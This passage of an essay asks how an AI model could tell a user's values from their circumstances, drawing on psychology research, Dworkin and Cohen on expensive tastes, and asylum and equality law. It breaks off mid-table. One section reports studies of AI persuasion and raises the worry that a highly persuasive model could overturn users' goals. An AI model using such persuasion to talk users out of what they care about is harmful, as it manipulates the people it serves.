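For *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson recruited 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 through the website of a French television programme. Each person rated how important ten of Schwartz's basic values, such as security and hedonism, were to them. They then rated the values again, either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to ten years later. The researchers compared forecasts with the memories of people ten years older, so 30-year-olds looking ahead and 40-year-olds looking back described the same decade of life.

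The people making forecasts predicted much less change than the people looking back remembered, a gap of roughly 0.9 standard deviations (standardised coefficient −0.46). The gap was smaller but still present among people over 50. The same team found smaller gaps in the same direction for personality (7,519 people) and for preferences such as a favourite food or hobby (7,130 people). They called this the end-of-history illusion, because people of every age seemed to think they had only just become the person they would remain.

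If the illusion is real, users overestimate the probability p that they will still have a desire in ten years, and so give that desire too much weight in long-term plans. In another of the team's experiments, with 170 people, those asked about their current favourite band said they would pay $129 on average to see it play in ten years. Those asked about their favourite band of ten years ago said they would pay $80 on average to see it that week.

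Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that Quoidbach and colleagues had relied on people's memories instead of measuring how much they changed. For personality, the team had partly addressed this by using the correlation between earlier and later scores, which equals 1 if nobody changes. It was 0.52 for 3,808 Americans who took a personality test twice, about ten years apart. In the team's own sample, it was 0.51 between remembered and present scores, and 0.65 between present and predicted scores. People seemed to remember about the right amount of change and to predict too little. The team had no such check for values.

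The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a subtler problem, and *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013) gives a version of it for psychologists. Suppose a woman rates tradition at 4 out of 7 and thinks that in ten years she is equally likely to rate it 2 or 6. She expects to change by 2 points. But her best single forecast is 4, and the researchers would count that as no change at all. If x is her rating today, X is her rating in ten years and E means the average over what may happen, the study compared

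|E[X] − x| with E|X − x|

The first can never be larger than the second, so even a person with perfect judgement can appear to underestimate change. According to the same post, the illusion largely disappeared when other readers reanalysed the data with this in mind, though only some of the data could be reanalysed this way.

Berreby reports that Ellenberg made a similar point about the questions on favourite food, music and so on. If someone thinks each of five favourites has a 40% chance of changing, "the same" is the right answer for each, yet they should expect two to change. If an assistant goes through a user's attributes one at a time, the user may correctly say "I'd probably keep it" each time, and the assistant's list of attributes the user would keep will be too long.

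Later work measured change as it happened, though in life satisfaction, which isn't a value. *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2020) used a survey that had followed American adults since the 1990s. Among 3,909 people, satisfaction changed on average by 0.15 points more than they had predicted, on a scale from 0 to 10. *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'* (Busseri and Harris, 2020) analysed 2,390 people from the same survey and found that 36% had expected too little change, 38% were accurate to the nearest point and 26% had expected too much. Together, the results suggest that people underestimate change slightly on average, but that many don't underestimate it at all. Even the small average error may be partly an artefact, because the best-guess problem applies here too.

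Asking people directly how much they will change avoids that problem, since changes in opposite directions no longer cancel out. Guo and Spina (2019) did this in *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*. On a scale from 1 to 7, British students rated the change in their values at 5.10 for the past ten years and 3.83 for the next ten, a large difference (d = 0.98, nearly one standard deviation). But these students were 22 on average, so the past decade had started when they were about 12, and they may have been right to expect less change in the next one. The experiments in *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality* fit this explanation. Adults under 40 thought they had become more open and extraverted but expected no further change, which is roughly how those traits develop on average.

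The Chinese students in Guo and Spina's study were younger still, and they gave almost identical figures for the past and the future (4.68 and 4.67). Guo and Spina attribute this to how close the students felt to their past selves, which leads people to infer that they have changed less. Whatever the reason, an assistant that corrected every user's forecast by the same amount would make some forecasts worse.

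People may misjudge change in others as well as in themselves. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, had 887 Americans rate how much various characteristics change over a lifetime. The participants thought personality changes less than nearly everything else. In long-running surveys of 166,971 people, personality changed about as much as life satisfaction, income and self-esteem, and often more. This is stronger evidence than the 2013 study because it includes measured change, but it covers only average results for personality traits. Most likely, many people underestimate how much their values will change, but by less than the original figures suggested.

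### Predicting from the wrong state

The persistence test concerns changed circumstances more than the passage of time, and here the evidence is better. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, argue that people exaggerate how far their future tastes will resemble their present ones. They see which way their tastes will move and underestimate the distance. One of their main examples comes from *Predicting Hunger* (1998), an experiment in which office workers chose a snack that they would receive a week later, either late in the afternoon, when they would be hungry, or just after lunch. Some made the choice while hungry and others after eating. These are the percentages who chose an unhealthy snack:

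| | Snack arrives when hungry | Snack arrives after lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Chose while hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Chose after lunch | 56% | 26% |

The workers allowed for their future hunger, but not enough. Those who chose while hungry still wanted too much junk food for a time when they would be full. Loewenstein and colleagues describe such errors with a formula. If u(c, s) is how much a person enjoys c in state s, then someone who is now in state s′ predicts

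ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α) u(c, s) + α u(c, s′)

An α of 0 means a perfect prediction, and an α of 1 means the person expects no change in taste. We can get a rough α from the table by treating the percentages as strengths of taste. The true difference between hungry and full is 78 − 26 = 52 points. Hungry workers choosing for a time after lunch missed by 16 points, so their α was about 0.3. Full workers choosing for a hungry afternoon missed by 22, so theirs was about 0.4.

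Suppose the care worker who buys marked-down food likes it 8 out of 10 today and would like it only 2 out of 10 if she were rich. With an α of 0.4, she will predict a liking of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4. She will sincerely tell an assistant that she would still shop that way quite often, and the persistence test will count some of her thrift as a value when nearly all of it is context. Her α may well be higher than the office workers', because they had felt both hunger and fullness every day of their lives, while she has never been rich.

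The bias also affects predictions about simpler changes, such as coming to own something. In one study that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people looked at a coffee mug, imagined owning it and said what they would sell it for. When they later received the mug, they asked for a significantly higher price.

### Defending a view one never held

The endorsement test has a different weakness. It assumes that users know their own opinions well enough to say which ones they would be glad to lose. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, approached 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. One was that governments ought to be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. When the participants turned the page, a slip carrying some of the original statements stuck to the back of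 the clipboard and uncovered reversed versions underneath. The email statement now had "permitted" in place of "forbidden", next to the participant's original rating. The researchers then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which now meant the opposite of what they had marked.

Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one of the two reversals, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view. They hadn't been indifferent to the questions, since the undetected reversals changed their answers by 4.4 points on average, and even extreme ratings of 1 or 9 were reversed without the participant noticing 31% of the time. People who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at noticing the reversals. In a later experiment of the same kind, *Self-delivered misinformation*, 72% of participants missed at least one of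 three altered answers.

Psychologists call this choice blindness. The experiment shows how easily people produce good reasons for a position that someone has wrongly attributed to them. It doesn't show that these people had no moral views, and Hall and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that the attitudes weren't real. The participants were explaining themselves to a stranger, from a form they had filled in minutes earlier and had little reason to suspect.

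An assistant can make that mistake without any trickery. Suppose it has wrongly recorded that a user eats halal because the local halal butcher is cheap. It then asks, "You eat halal to save money, so would you be happy to hear about other options?" A busy user might say yes and add that food prices are terrible. The assistant would then wrongly classify the diet as context and have a quotation from the user that seems to support this. It would do better to ask, "Why do you eat halal?" without including its guess.

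### Judging which answer is the real one

A user may say one week that they would be glad to be argued out of their diet, and the next that they would hate it. Someone interpreting these answers, such as a developer writing rules for the assistant, may want to know which one reflects the real person. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014), in *Value Judgments and the True Self*, found that observers answer such questions partly by their own moral values. Observers were more likely to say that someone's true self had emerged when they thought the person's behaviour had changed for the better.

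Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two of the three studies with 803 Americans. They reported effects as partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in answers that a factor explains after setting aside the other factors. The preference for good changes over bad ones was 0.20, about half the 0.39 in the original study of 130 people. But the match between a change and the observer's own politics had a much larger effect than before, at 0.35 compared with 0.04 in the original sample of 201. Both liberals and conservatives saw the true self in changes that suited their own side.

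A secular developer may therefore take the first week's answer as the user's real view and the second as the result of family pressure, while a devout developer does the reverse, and neither has learned anything about the user. People also tend to think of their true selves as good, as Lee and Feldman note, so a user who has been persuaded of something may feel that they have become who they always were. They would feel this after almost any change they now approve of, which is one more reason to give little weight to approval afterwards.

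### What AI persuasion does to the endorsement test

One could try to reason the user out of the attribute instead of asking a hypothetical question. This looked promising in 2024, when *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, reported on 2,190 Americans who each described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, argued against the theory over three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

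A conspiracy theory is a belief about what happened, so correcting it should not change the person's standard, just as correcting Gareth's belief about gluten would not change his. Even so, only about a quarter of the believers came to think the theory was more likely false than true. People may hold on to a factual error because of pride, habit or distrust of the source, so resisting the argument does not make an attribute a value. If it did, a theory about a faked moon landing would be a value for most of the remaining believers.

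Later experiments dealt with political and moral questions, which also involve users' standards. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate online against another person or GPT-4. Some opponents also received personal details about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation, the kind of details an assistant already has if it keeps a profile of its user. GPT-4 had 81% higher odds than a human opponent of moving people towards its side when it had those details, but no reliable advantage without them.

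*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Personal details mattered little compared with how developers had trained and instructed the model. Training a model for persuasion increased its persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and instructions increased it by as much as 27%. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports that AI out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. The effect on donations means the models changed what people did as well as what they told a researcher.

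Whether someone can talk Ruth out of her vegetarianism therefore depends on who is talking as well as on Ruth. This means that being able to talk someone out of an attribute doesn't show that it was context. Suppose a canvasser for the beef industry fails on Monday and a model trained for persuasion succeeds on Tuesday. If being persuadable made Ruth's diet context, it would have changed from a value to context overnight, though she began both conversations with the same reasons. Every improvement in persuasion would also reclassify more of what users care about as context, which an assistant may work around.

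Asking users before the reasoning starts may not be enough to protect the endorsement test. *New circumstances, new values?* (Armstrong, 2017) gives a reason. Most people object to brainwashing, but hardly anyone objects to a pleasant ten-minute conversation with someone they disagree with. No human can overturn most other people's goals in ten minutes, but an AI might be able to, in which case the conversation would be brainwashing. A user who says "Go on, try to change my mind" is agreeing to the kind of conversation they have had before. We can't tell to what extent they would still agree if they knew that this one could overturn their goals.

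Armstrong offers an argument but no data, and none of these experiments shows a model rewriting anyone's goals. The worry still applies in a milder form, because a user who invites a debate probably doesn't expect an opponent who argues better than a champion debater. The assistant can learn more from what changed the user's mind than from whether it changed. Gareth's caution rested on a mistake if one sentence about digestion, in a leaflet without any argument, would have moved him just as far. If he moves only when a tireless and charming opponent answers everything he says, the assistant has learned more about the opponent than about him.

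### Asking better questions

The evidence that people answer questions about concrete scenarios more reliably than abstract ones is mixed. Hall and colleagues gave half of their participants statements of general principles and the other half statements about current issues, such as sheltering migrants whom the government had ordered to leave. People corrected 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed statements about issues, which was not a reliable difference. Politically active people did notice more reversals when the statements concerned current issues.

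Concreteness probably helps more with projection bias, if it makes the user think about getting used to things. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a study in which healthy people rated life on dialysis at 0.39 and patients rated it at 0.56, on a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (perfect health). Other researchers had healthy people think about how they would adapt to a serious condition, which brought their estimates of life with it closer to patients' own. An assistant could likewise ask the care worker to picture an ordinary Tuesday two years after the inheritance, when the money no longer feels new, and to say what is in her basket. It could also ask how likely she is to have changed, which avoids the problem with single best guesses.

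Asking more than once helps because the first answer may reflect a passing state. Someone who has eaten lentils for nine days may say they would never eat them again if they had the money. The assistant can ask before and after payday, or before and after dinner, and trust the parts of the answer that stay the same. It shouldn't show the user their earlier answer, since people tend to defend any answer attributed to them.

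Questions about past changes are probably the best of the three. Quoidbach and colleagues' comparison suggests that people remember roughly how much they have changed, at least in personality. But memory is biased too. Guo and Spina describe research in which students who took a skills course remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, presumably because they expected the course to help. So it is safer to ask about events than about attitudes. For example, Quoidbach and colleagues asked people whether they still had the same best friend as ten years ago, which is hard to misremember.

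A good question for the care worker would be, "What did you start buying after your last pay rise, and what did you keep buying anyway?" The assistant might ask a user who moved abroad whether they continued to keep halal in the first year, when nobody they knew was watching. Many users have never been through the relevant change. Someone who has always been poor, for example, can't recall what they did when they had more money. The assistant can still ask what they would do with more money, but it should record the verdict as undetermined until they have more.

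## The origin test: was the attribute chosen or imposed?

The origin test classifies an attribute as a value if the user chose it and as context if it was imposed on them. The test depends on how the user came to have the attribute, so it requires no predictions.

People often use this test. Suppose two men live without a dog, one because his landlord forbids pets and the other because he decided against having one. We might tell the first man about a flat that allows dogs, but we would leave the second alone. The test gives the right answer for both men, and also for a peanut allergy and a redundancy. It also has moral appeal, since it seems unfair to hold people to what others forced on them and disrespectful to work around what they chose for themselves.

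A religion acquired in childhood is a much harder case for the test. Yusuf grew up in a Muslim family, has kept halal since before he could read and has never seriously thought about stopping. His flatmate Tom converted to Islam at 30, after two years of reading and argument. They now follow the same diet, and either would be upset to find pork in a stew. The origin test counts Tom's diet as a value and Yusuf's as context, so an assistant that followed it would respect Tom's diet but look for ways around Yusuf's.

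A defender of the test could say that Yusuf chose his diet by never giving it up. Political philosophers have examined this reply closely because they needed a similar distinction between people and their circumstances to decide which disadvantages society should compensate.

### Expensive tastes

In *What Is Equality?* (1981), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined a man called Louis who deliberately acquires a taste for plovers' eggs and old claret, and so needs more money than other people to be as content as they are. If justice required everyone to have equal welfare, meaning equal enjoyment or equally satisfied preferences, the rest of society would have to give Louis the extra money.

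Dworkin disagrees and thinks justice should equalise resources instead. He assigns tastes and ambitions to the person, and physical and mental powers to the person's circumstances. Someone whose legs are paralysed therefore has a claim to extra resources, but someone who wants better wine does not. In the two-place model, he puts tastes in the standard v and powers in the circumstances c, and society compensates only for bad luck in c.

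Dworkin makes an exception for cravings, which are tastes that people wish they didn't have because they interfere with what they want to do with their lives. Clayton (2000), in *The Resources of Liberal Equality*, reports an example from Dworkin's later work of a person who finds tap water unbearable, sees no good reason for this and would rather not feel that way. Dworkin treats such a taste as a handicap.

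Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, agrees with Dworkin that Louis should pay for his own eggs, but only because Louis chose to develop the taste. To separate his explanation from Dworkin's, he compares Paul, who loves photography, with Fred, who loves fishing. Fishing is cheap, but Paul can't afford photography. He hates fishing and could not have helped hating it. Cohen thinks equality requires subsidizing Paul's photography. Dworkin has to refuse the subsidy, because Paul could afford to go fishing as easily as Fred can.

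The case of someone who chose a taste and now regrets it also clarifies the disagreement. Cohen imagines a music lover whose teacher warned him that a certain interest would only frustrate him.

| Person | Chose the taste? | Glad to have it? | Help under Dworkin's rule? | Help under Cohen's 1989 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louis, who taught himself to love plovers' eggs | Yes | Yes | No | No |
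| Paul, who loves photography | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The person who can't bear tap water | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The music lover who ignored the warning | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Dworkin's answers match the column about being glad, and Cohen's match the column about choice. Clayton calls Dworkin's view an endorsement test, and it is closer to Frankfurt's question of whether a person wants to have a desire than to the question of whether they would welcome being reasoned out of it. Cohen's view is an origin test. The two tests give the same answers about Louis and the tap water, so examples like those can't settle which test is right.

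Cohen argues that Dworkin's rule looks plausible only because being glad to have a taste usually goes with having chosen it. He suspects that Dworkin would have less sympathy for the music lover if he heard about the teacher's warning. He also imagines offering a free and painless therapy to someone who acquired an expensive taste innocently. Cohen thinks a person who accepts should get it, whether they give up the taste with relief or with some regret. He concludes that identifying with a taste matters to justice only as a sign of choice.

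That may be right about who should get the therapy, but an assistant has good reason to care whether a user would regret losing an interest. A user who would give up photography because film costs too much, but would regret it, still judges a weekend by whether they took any good pictures, while a user who would be relieved to lose the interest probably doesn't.

### The continuity test

Clayton sets out two replies Dworkin made to Cohen in *Sovereign Virtue* (2000). The first is that nobody fully chooses their tastes. Louis cultivated his love of claret because he already thought a refined life was better, and he didn't choose to think that. If people have to pay only for the tastes they chose, nobody has to pay for any taste, and Cohen's view becomes the equality of welfare that both philosophers reject.

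The second reply is that people don't regard their convictions as misfortunes. Dworkin thinks it would be bizarre for a man to ask his fellow citizens for compensation because he had the bad luck to find Mozart more intriguing than hip-hop. This became known as the continuity test. Begon (2021), in *Disadvantage, disagreement, and disability*, traces the name to the philosopher Andrew Williams. On this test, a condition counts as a disadvantage only if it is one according to the person's own view of a good life.

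Clayton supports the test with a story about two friends who want to play football. One of them, Michael, happens to acquire a taste for cricket, which costs more. He enjoys less welfare than before, but he welcomes the change and thinks his life is now more successful than his friend's. It seems implausible that Michael should get extra money for what he sees as good luck, even though he didn't choose the new taste.

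Cohen can answer that people like Paul and Michael are glad to have their tastes but regret that they are expensive. Someone with an expensive taste in music may say that in a perfect world he would have chosen the same taste, but also for it to be cheap. He takes responsibility for his personality but not for what it costs to satisfy. Clayton replies that the comparison has to be between people. Paul may sincerely regret living among philistines whose indifference keeps photography expensive, but if he thinks his life is no less successful than Fred's, he can't honestly claim to be worse off than Fred.

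Clayton's reply matters for dividing resources between Paul and Fred, but an assistant planning Paul's weekend doesn't have to compare them. Dworkin and Cohen agree on the point that matters for the plan, which is that photography is one of Paul's ends. Cohen wants to subsidise it and would not treat it as an obstacle to a cheaper day by the river. He thinks Paul's bad luck is the price of photography, and that price is context on any view.

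The origin test therefore takes a distinction that Cohen drew to decide who should pay for a person's ends and uses it to decide what those ends are, which is a different question. A court might reasonably ask whether Yusuf chose to be a Muslim before deciding whether the public should pay his fare to a distant mosque, but he would still want to get there whatever the court decided.

The continuity test also has problems, and Begon describes two. First, people can be mistaken about their disadvantages. A disabled person may have absorbed such low expectations that having no chance of meaningful work seems normal, which is the kind of adaptive preference that also causes problems for the persistence test. Second, people in the same situation can disagree. If one deaf person considers deafness a misfortune and another doesn't, a state that followed the test would help only one of them.

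The second difficulty is serious for a state, which has to treat citizens alike, but much less so for an assistant that advises one user at a time. Begon's solution, which is useful to both, is to ask whether people think they lack something they are entitled to, rather than whether they think the condition makes their life worse. A deaf user who doesn't want to hear may still be annoyed that a lecture has no captions, and an assistant can look for a captioned version without treating the deafness as a problem.

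### How Cohen changed his rule

The philosopher Thomas Scanlon raised a difficult case for anyone who uses choice as the test. A person's religion may make them feel guilty and so lower their welfare, but it seems odd to compensate them for this, as if their religion were bad luck.

Cohen rejects the claim that believers choose their religion, which the defender of the origin test wanted to make about Yusuf. Most people acquire a religion as they acquire a language, through upbringing, and they don't choose to keep it either. A convinced believer doesn't choose to go on believing, just as he doesn't choose to go on believing that the world is round. Yusuf has stayed a Muslim because he thinks Islam is true, and if that counts as a choice, so does holding any other belief.

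Cohen accepts that the guilt is unchosen, but he adds a second condition to his rule. He thinks society should compensate people for disadvantages that don't result from their choices and that they would choose not to suffer. The guilty believer fails the second condition because he thinks he ought to feel guilty. A poor believer who can't afford a pilgrimage meets it because he would gladly have a cheaper ticket. Cohen also discusses a man who wants to build a monument to his god. The man may have a claim to help if the monument merely happens to be expensive, but not if his religion demands it because it is expensive, since the cost would then be part of its purpose.

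The origin test gives an assistant a good way to handle the burdens that come with a value. During Ramadan, Yusuf goes hungry in the daytime and takes a 40-minute bus to the halal butcher. The hunger is part of the fast, and he would not choose to be without it, but the bus ride is just a nuisance. An assistant should look for a nearer halal butcher and should not suggest that he eat during the day.

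Cohen thinks the amendment makes almost no difference to policy, but he admits that it introduces a new idea, because what a person would choose is not a kind of choice. This concession is significant for the origin test because religion acquired in childhood forced Cohen, the philosopher who most carefully defended drawing the line at choice, to ask what people would want to be rid of.

Cohen later moved further in the same direction. His essay "Expensive Taste Rides Again" (2004), which Knight discusses in *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment* (2009), makes two changes. The first clarifies the role of price. Suppose Steve learned to love steak when it cost £2, the same as a hamburger, and it now costs £10 for reasons he couldn't have foreseen. Steve is responsible for liking steak but not for having an expensive taste, and Cohen says only the second kind of responsibility matters.

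The other change is more radical. Cohen now separates brute tastes, such as his own liking for Diet Coke, from judgmental tastes, which rest on a judgement that something is worth having. He no longer thinks people must pay for an expensive judgmental taste merely because they chose to develop it. Someone who believes that opera is among the best things in life can't reasonably be expected to avoid learning to love it, and asking them to give it up because of the price would alienate them from something deep in themselves. Dworkin refuses to help people with their expensive tastes because they approve of those tastes, but Cohen now treats that approval as a reason to help.

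Knight objects that this leaves Cohen with almost nobody to refuse help. People who set out to acquire a taste nearly always have some judgement behind the attempt. Even a man who orders his drinks by rolling dice, and gets hooked on Diet Coke as a result, has judged that dice are a good way to decide. If it is unreasonable to expect people to act against their judgements, he should get help too, and Cohen's position becomes very hard to distinguish from equality of welfare. Knight suggests that a strong judgement might instead reduce a person's responsibility for a taste, by an amount that depends on how painful it would have been to act against that judgement.

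The two sides have moved closer on the question that matters for an assistant, since both now consider whether people judge their tastes worth having. They still draw opposite conclusions about who should pay, and choice now plays little role in Cohen's theory except with tastes like the one for Diet Coke.

### Most of what people care about is unchosen

Yusuf's case is common. Hardly anyone chose their first language, their brothers and sisters or the landscape they feel at home in. McClung supported Rangers because of his father. A test that counted all these as context would leave most people with very few values.

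The political philosopher Michael Sandel made a related objection to liberal theories of justice in *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982). He argues that some attachments are constitutive: they partly make up who a person is. People discover that they belong to a family, a community or a nation, and they could not step back from all such ties to choose among them, because nobody would be left to choose. He thinks someone without these ties would lack character and moral depth, and would be no freer than anyone else.

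Sandel shows what can go wrong when institutions treat such ties as choices. In *Democracy's Discontent* (1996), he discusses a Connecticut law that gave workers the right not to work on their sabbath. The US Supreme Court struck it down in *Estate of Thornton v. Caldor* (1985), and one of the judges remarked that all employees would value the right to select their day off. Sandel points out that people who observe a sabbath rest on the day their religion requires, not a day they select. An assistant would make the same mistake if it recorded "prefers Saturdays off" about an observant Jewish user and then offered a higher-paid Saturday shift as a trade.

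Will Kymlicka replied to Sandel in *Liberalism, Community, and Culture* (1989) that people can question any particular attachment, even if they can't question all of them at once. That seems true, since people leave religions and break with their families. But people can question an attachment they didn't choose. Even if Yusuf decided next year that he no longer believes, his diet until then would still have come from his upbringing.

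Harry Frankfurt adds that people's inability to choose otherwise can show how much they care. In "The Importance of What We Care About" (1982), he calls this volitional necessity and illustrates it with Martin Luther's declaration that he could do no other. Luther could physically have backed down, but he couldn't bring himself to because he cared too much. He wasn't overpowered the way an addict can be by a craving, and he had no wish to care less. A parent who can't bring herself to move abroad without her children is in a similar position.

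By contrast, the desires that people most clearly choose are often minor. Cohen quotes Frankfurt's observation that someone may come to want to see a certain film just by deciding which film to see. Under the origin test, that desire is a value and the parent's love for her children is context. An assistant that relied on the test would protect a plan to see a film but treat the children as a constraint on where she can work.

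### Many circumstances are chosen

The test also fails in the other direction, because a chosen attribute can be context. Suppose a user chose to take out a mortgage and now pays £1,100 a month. When they ask for a cheap week of meals, the payment is context because it limits what they can spend on food, and they don't value the payment itself. The same goes for a job with night shifts, or a flat without an oven that the user took because it was near the station. People choose these things for the sake of something else and have to accept the constraints that come with them.

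A defender of the origin test could reasonably say that the user chose the house and not the payments, but this requires asking what the user wanted the mortgage for. Once we know that, we can tell context from value without the origin test.

Sometimes a person chooses a risk but not the attribute that results from it. Dworkin distinguishes brute luck from option luck, the outcome of a gamble the person could have declined. If a user breaks a leg skiing, the injury is bad option luck. That may affect whether other people should pay for the treatment, but if the user wants a hotel with a lift, it makes no difference whether they broke the leg on a ski slope or on ice outside their front door. Cohen sees no moral difference between someone who irresponsibly acquires an expensive taste and someone who irresponsibly loses a valuable ability, since both are responsible for their situation. But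 the first has changed what they want, while the second has changed what they can do.

### Choice comes in degrees

Tom's conversion was a choice if anything is, but it depended on things he hadn't chosen. He has always liked arguing about big questions, and when he was 28, his employer happened to seat him next to a colleague who prayed at lunchtime. Dworkin's argument that nobody fully chooses their tastes also applies to conversions. If a choice has to be free of all such influences, the origin test classifies every attribute as context.

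Cohen accepts that his view may draw political philosophy into the problem of free will, and says this would be no reason to abandon the argument. His more practical answer is that nothing about a person's situation is wholly due to choice, but choices can be more or less genuine. For example, the more relevant information someone had when they chose, the less reason they have to complain about the result. We don't have to say exactly how much information a choice requires.

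This works fairly well for compensation, because someone with half a claim can get half a payment. It is less useful to an assistant. Suppose we could establish that Tom's conversion was 70% choice, since he had read a good deal about Islamic law but knew little about fasting. That might affect how much sympathy he deserves in his first Ramadan, but we still wouldn't know how much he minds eating pork. He might mind it exactly as much as Yusuf does.

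The test would be hard to apply even if we knew what counted as a choice. An assistant seldom knows how a user came to have an attribute, and the user may not know either. People tend to remember their past as more deliberate than it was, so someone who went into nursing because a friend was applying may sincerely describe it as a vocation. Asking could also give offence, for example if a user who wanted help planning dinner were asked whether they chose their religion or were born into it.

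### Replacing choosing with affirming

The obvious way to fix the origin test is to count an attribute as chosen if the person later affirms it. Yusuf didn't choose Islam at the age of four, but he affirms it now, and perhaps that is enough. Kaplow (2006), in *Choosing Expensive Tastes*, adopts a similarly broad definition of choice for convenience. He counts a taste as voluntarily chosen if the person would have chosen it anyway, or could change it and has voluntarily kept it.

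We could make this change in two ways. The first is to count an attribute as a value if the user either chose it or affirms it now. Yusuf's diet then counts as a value, but so does the mortgage of a user who regrets signing it, because they chose it. The second is to count an attribute as a value only if the user affirms it now. Yusuf's diet is then a value, and the regretted mortgage and the peanut allergy are context. These verdicts are right so far, but they don't depend on the attribute's origin, so we would reach the same ones without knowing the user's history.

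So the version that works has become the simple endorsement test, which is based on whether the user wants to have the attribute. It misclassifies Gareth's avoidance of gluten in the same way.

The test could still give history some role by counting affirmation only if the person could have given up the attribute, much as Elster's check for adaptation requires freedom to do otherwise. But it isn't clear what makes an opportunity to leave real. Suppose Yusuf could leave Islam at any time, but his parents would never speak to him again. If that consequence is too severe for him to have had a choice, his diet goes back to being context, and what he values depends on his parents' temper. If he did have a choice, it is hard to explain why less pressure would ever remove one.

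Origin still has a modest use as a warning. If a user says they love a career their father forced on them, an assistant has some reason to ask another question before relying on that statement. The history is evidence about whether the endorsement is sound, much as procedural independence was in Gerald Dworkin's early theory, but it isn't decisive by itself.

### Immutable characteristics in law

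Courts have had to decide which characteristics the law should protect, and their best-known answers combine what people can't change with what they deeply care about. In *Matter of Acosta* (1985), the US Board of Immigration Appeals considered the asylum claim of a man who had helped found a taxi drivers' cooperative in El Salvador. Guerrillas had threatened the drivers for refusing to join work stoppages. To qualify, he had to fear persecution because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group, and he argued that the drivers were such a group.

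The Board looked at what the other four grounds have in common. It concluded that members of a social group must share a characteristic they cannot change, or should not be required to change because it is fundamental to their identities or consciences. Sex, colour and family ties are examples of the first kind, and religious faith is an example of the second. The taxi drivers did not qualify because they could change jobs.

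The first kind includes some characteristics that people chose. The Board said that a shared past experience, such as having been a military leader, could qualify in some circumstances. A former officer may have volunteered, but he can't change that now. The Board cared about whether people could escape persecution by changing the characteristic, and very little about how they came to have it.

*Acosta* remains the starting point for defining social groups in American asylum law, though a later decision replaced its standard for how likely persecution must be. Since *Matter of M-E-V-G-* (2014), a group must also have clear limits, and its society must see it as distinct. In *Matter of K-E-S-G-* (2025), the Board held that a group defined only by sex, or by sex and nationality, is too broad, even though *Acosta* had named sex as a typical innate characteristic. Britain's Nationality and Borders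 Act 2022 contains a definition much like the one in *Acosta*.

The Supreme Court of Canada took a similar approach to equality rights in *Corbiere v. Canada* (1999). Canada's Charter of Rights prohibits discrimination on listed grounds, such as race, religion and sex, and lets judges add similar ones. A federal law allowed members of some First Nations bands to vote in band elections only if they lived on the reserve. The Court held that these grounds cover characteristics that people can't change, or can't change without unacceptable harm to their personal identity. It then added off-reserve residence to the protected grounds.

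Some of those members had left because the reserve had no housing or work for them, and others wanted to live elsewhere. The origin test would separate the two groups. The Court did not have to separate them. It described living on or off the reserve as a profound decision for band members, "assuming choice is possible".

The Court still uses *Corbiere*. In *Fraser v. Canada* (2020), it confirmed that unequal treatment can be discriminatory even when it follows from a person's own choices. In *Dickson v. Vuntut Gwitchin First Nation* (2024), it built on *Corbiere* in the case of a woman who wanted to serve on her First Nation's council. She lived far from its land, partly because her son needed medical care in the city. The Court accepted that the council's residence rule treated her unequally on a protected ground, but she lost because another section of the Charter shields Indigenous rights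 from such challenges.

Both courts could group attributes people can't change with attributes they value deeply because the courts were deciding whether it is fair to demand that a person change. "I can't" and "I shouldn't have to" are equally good answers to that demand. An assistant can also treat the two kinds of attribute alike, as long as nobody is offering the user a way to change them. It shouldn't suggest peanuts to a user with an allergy or pork to Yusuf, and it doesn't need to know which of these restrictions is context.

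The difference appears when change becomes possible and has no downside. Neighbours might attack one refugee because they think her epilepsy is a curse, and another because of her faith. The *Acosta* definition covers both characteristics in the same sentence. If each woman later asks an assistant about a new treatment that would remove the characteristic she was attacked for, the first will want to know where she can get it, and the second will be appalled that anyone developed it.

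## Asking what the attribute does in a particular request

The difference between epilepsy and faith didn't affect the two refugees' asylum claims, but it mattered as soon as someone offered to remove the attribute. This suggests that an assistant shouldn't look for one label that fits an attribute everywhere. The role test instead classifies the part an attribute plays in a single request:

- Cause: the attribute explains why the user wants something.
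- Condition: the user wants something only if the attribute holds.
- Object: the attribute is what the user wants, or part of it.

Being a parent can play any of these parts, even for the same person. Nadia is divorced and is bringing up her six-year-old daughter, Leila. In one month she makes three requests:

| Nadia's request | Part that being a parent plays | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
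| Which charity does most to cut air pollution? She began to care about this when Leila was born, but she wants clean air for everyone. | Cause | Recommend the most effective charity, wherever it works |
| Which jobs would get her home by seven? She wants to put Leila to bed. | Condition | Look for early finishes for as long as Leila has a bedtime |
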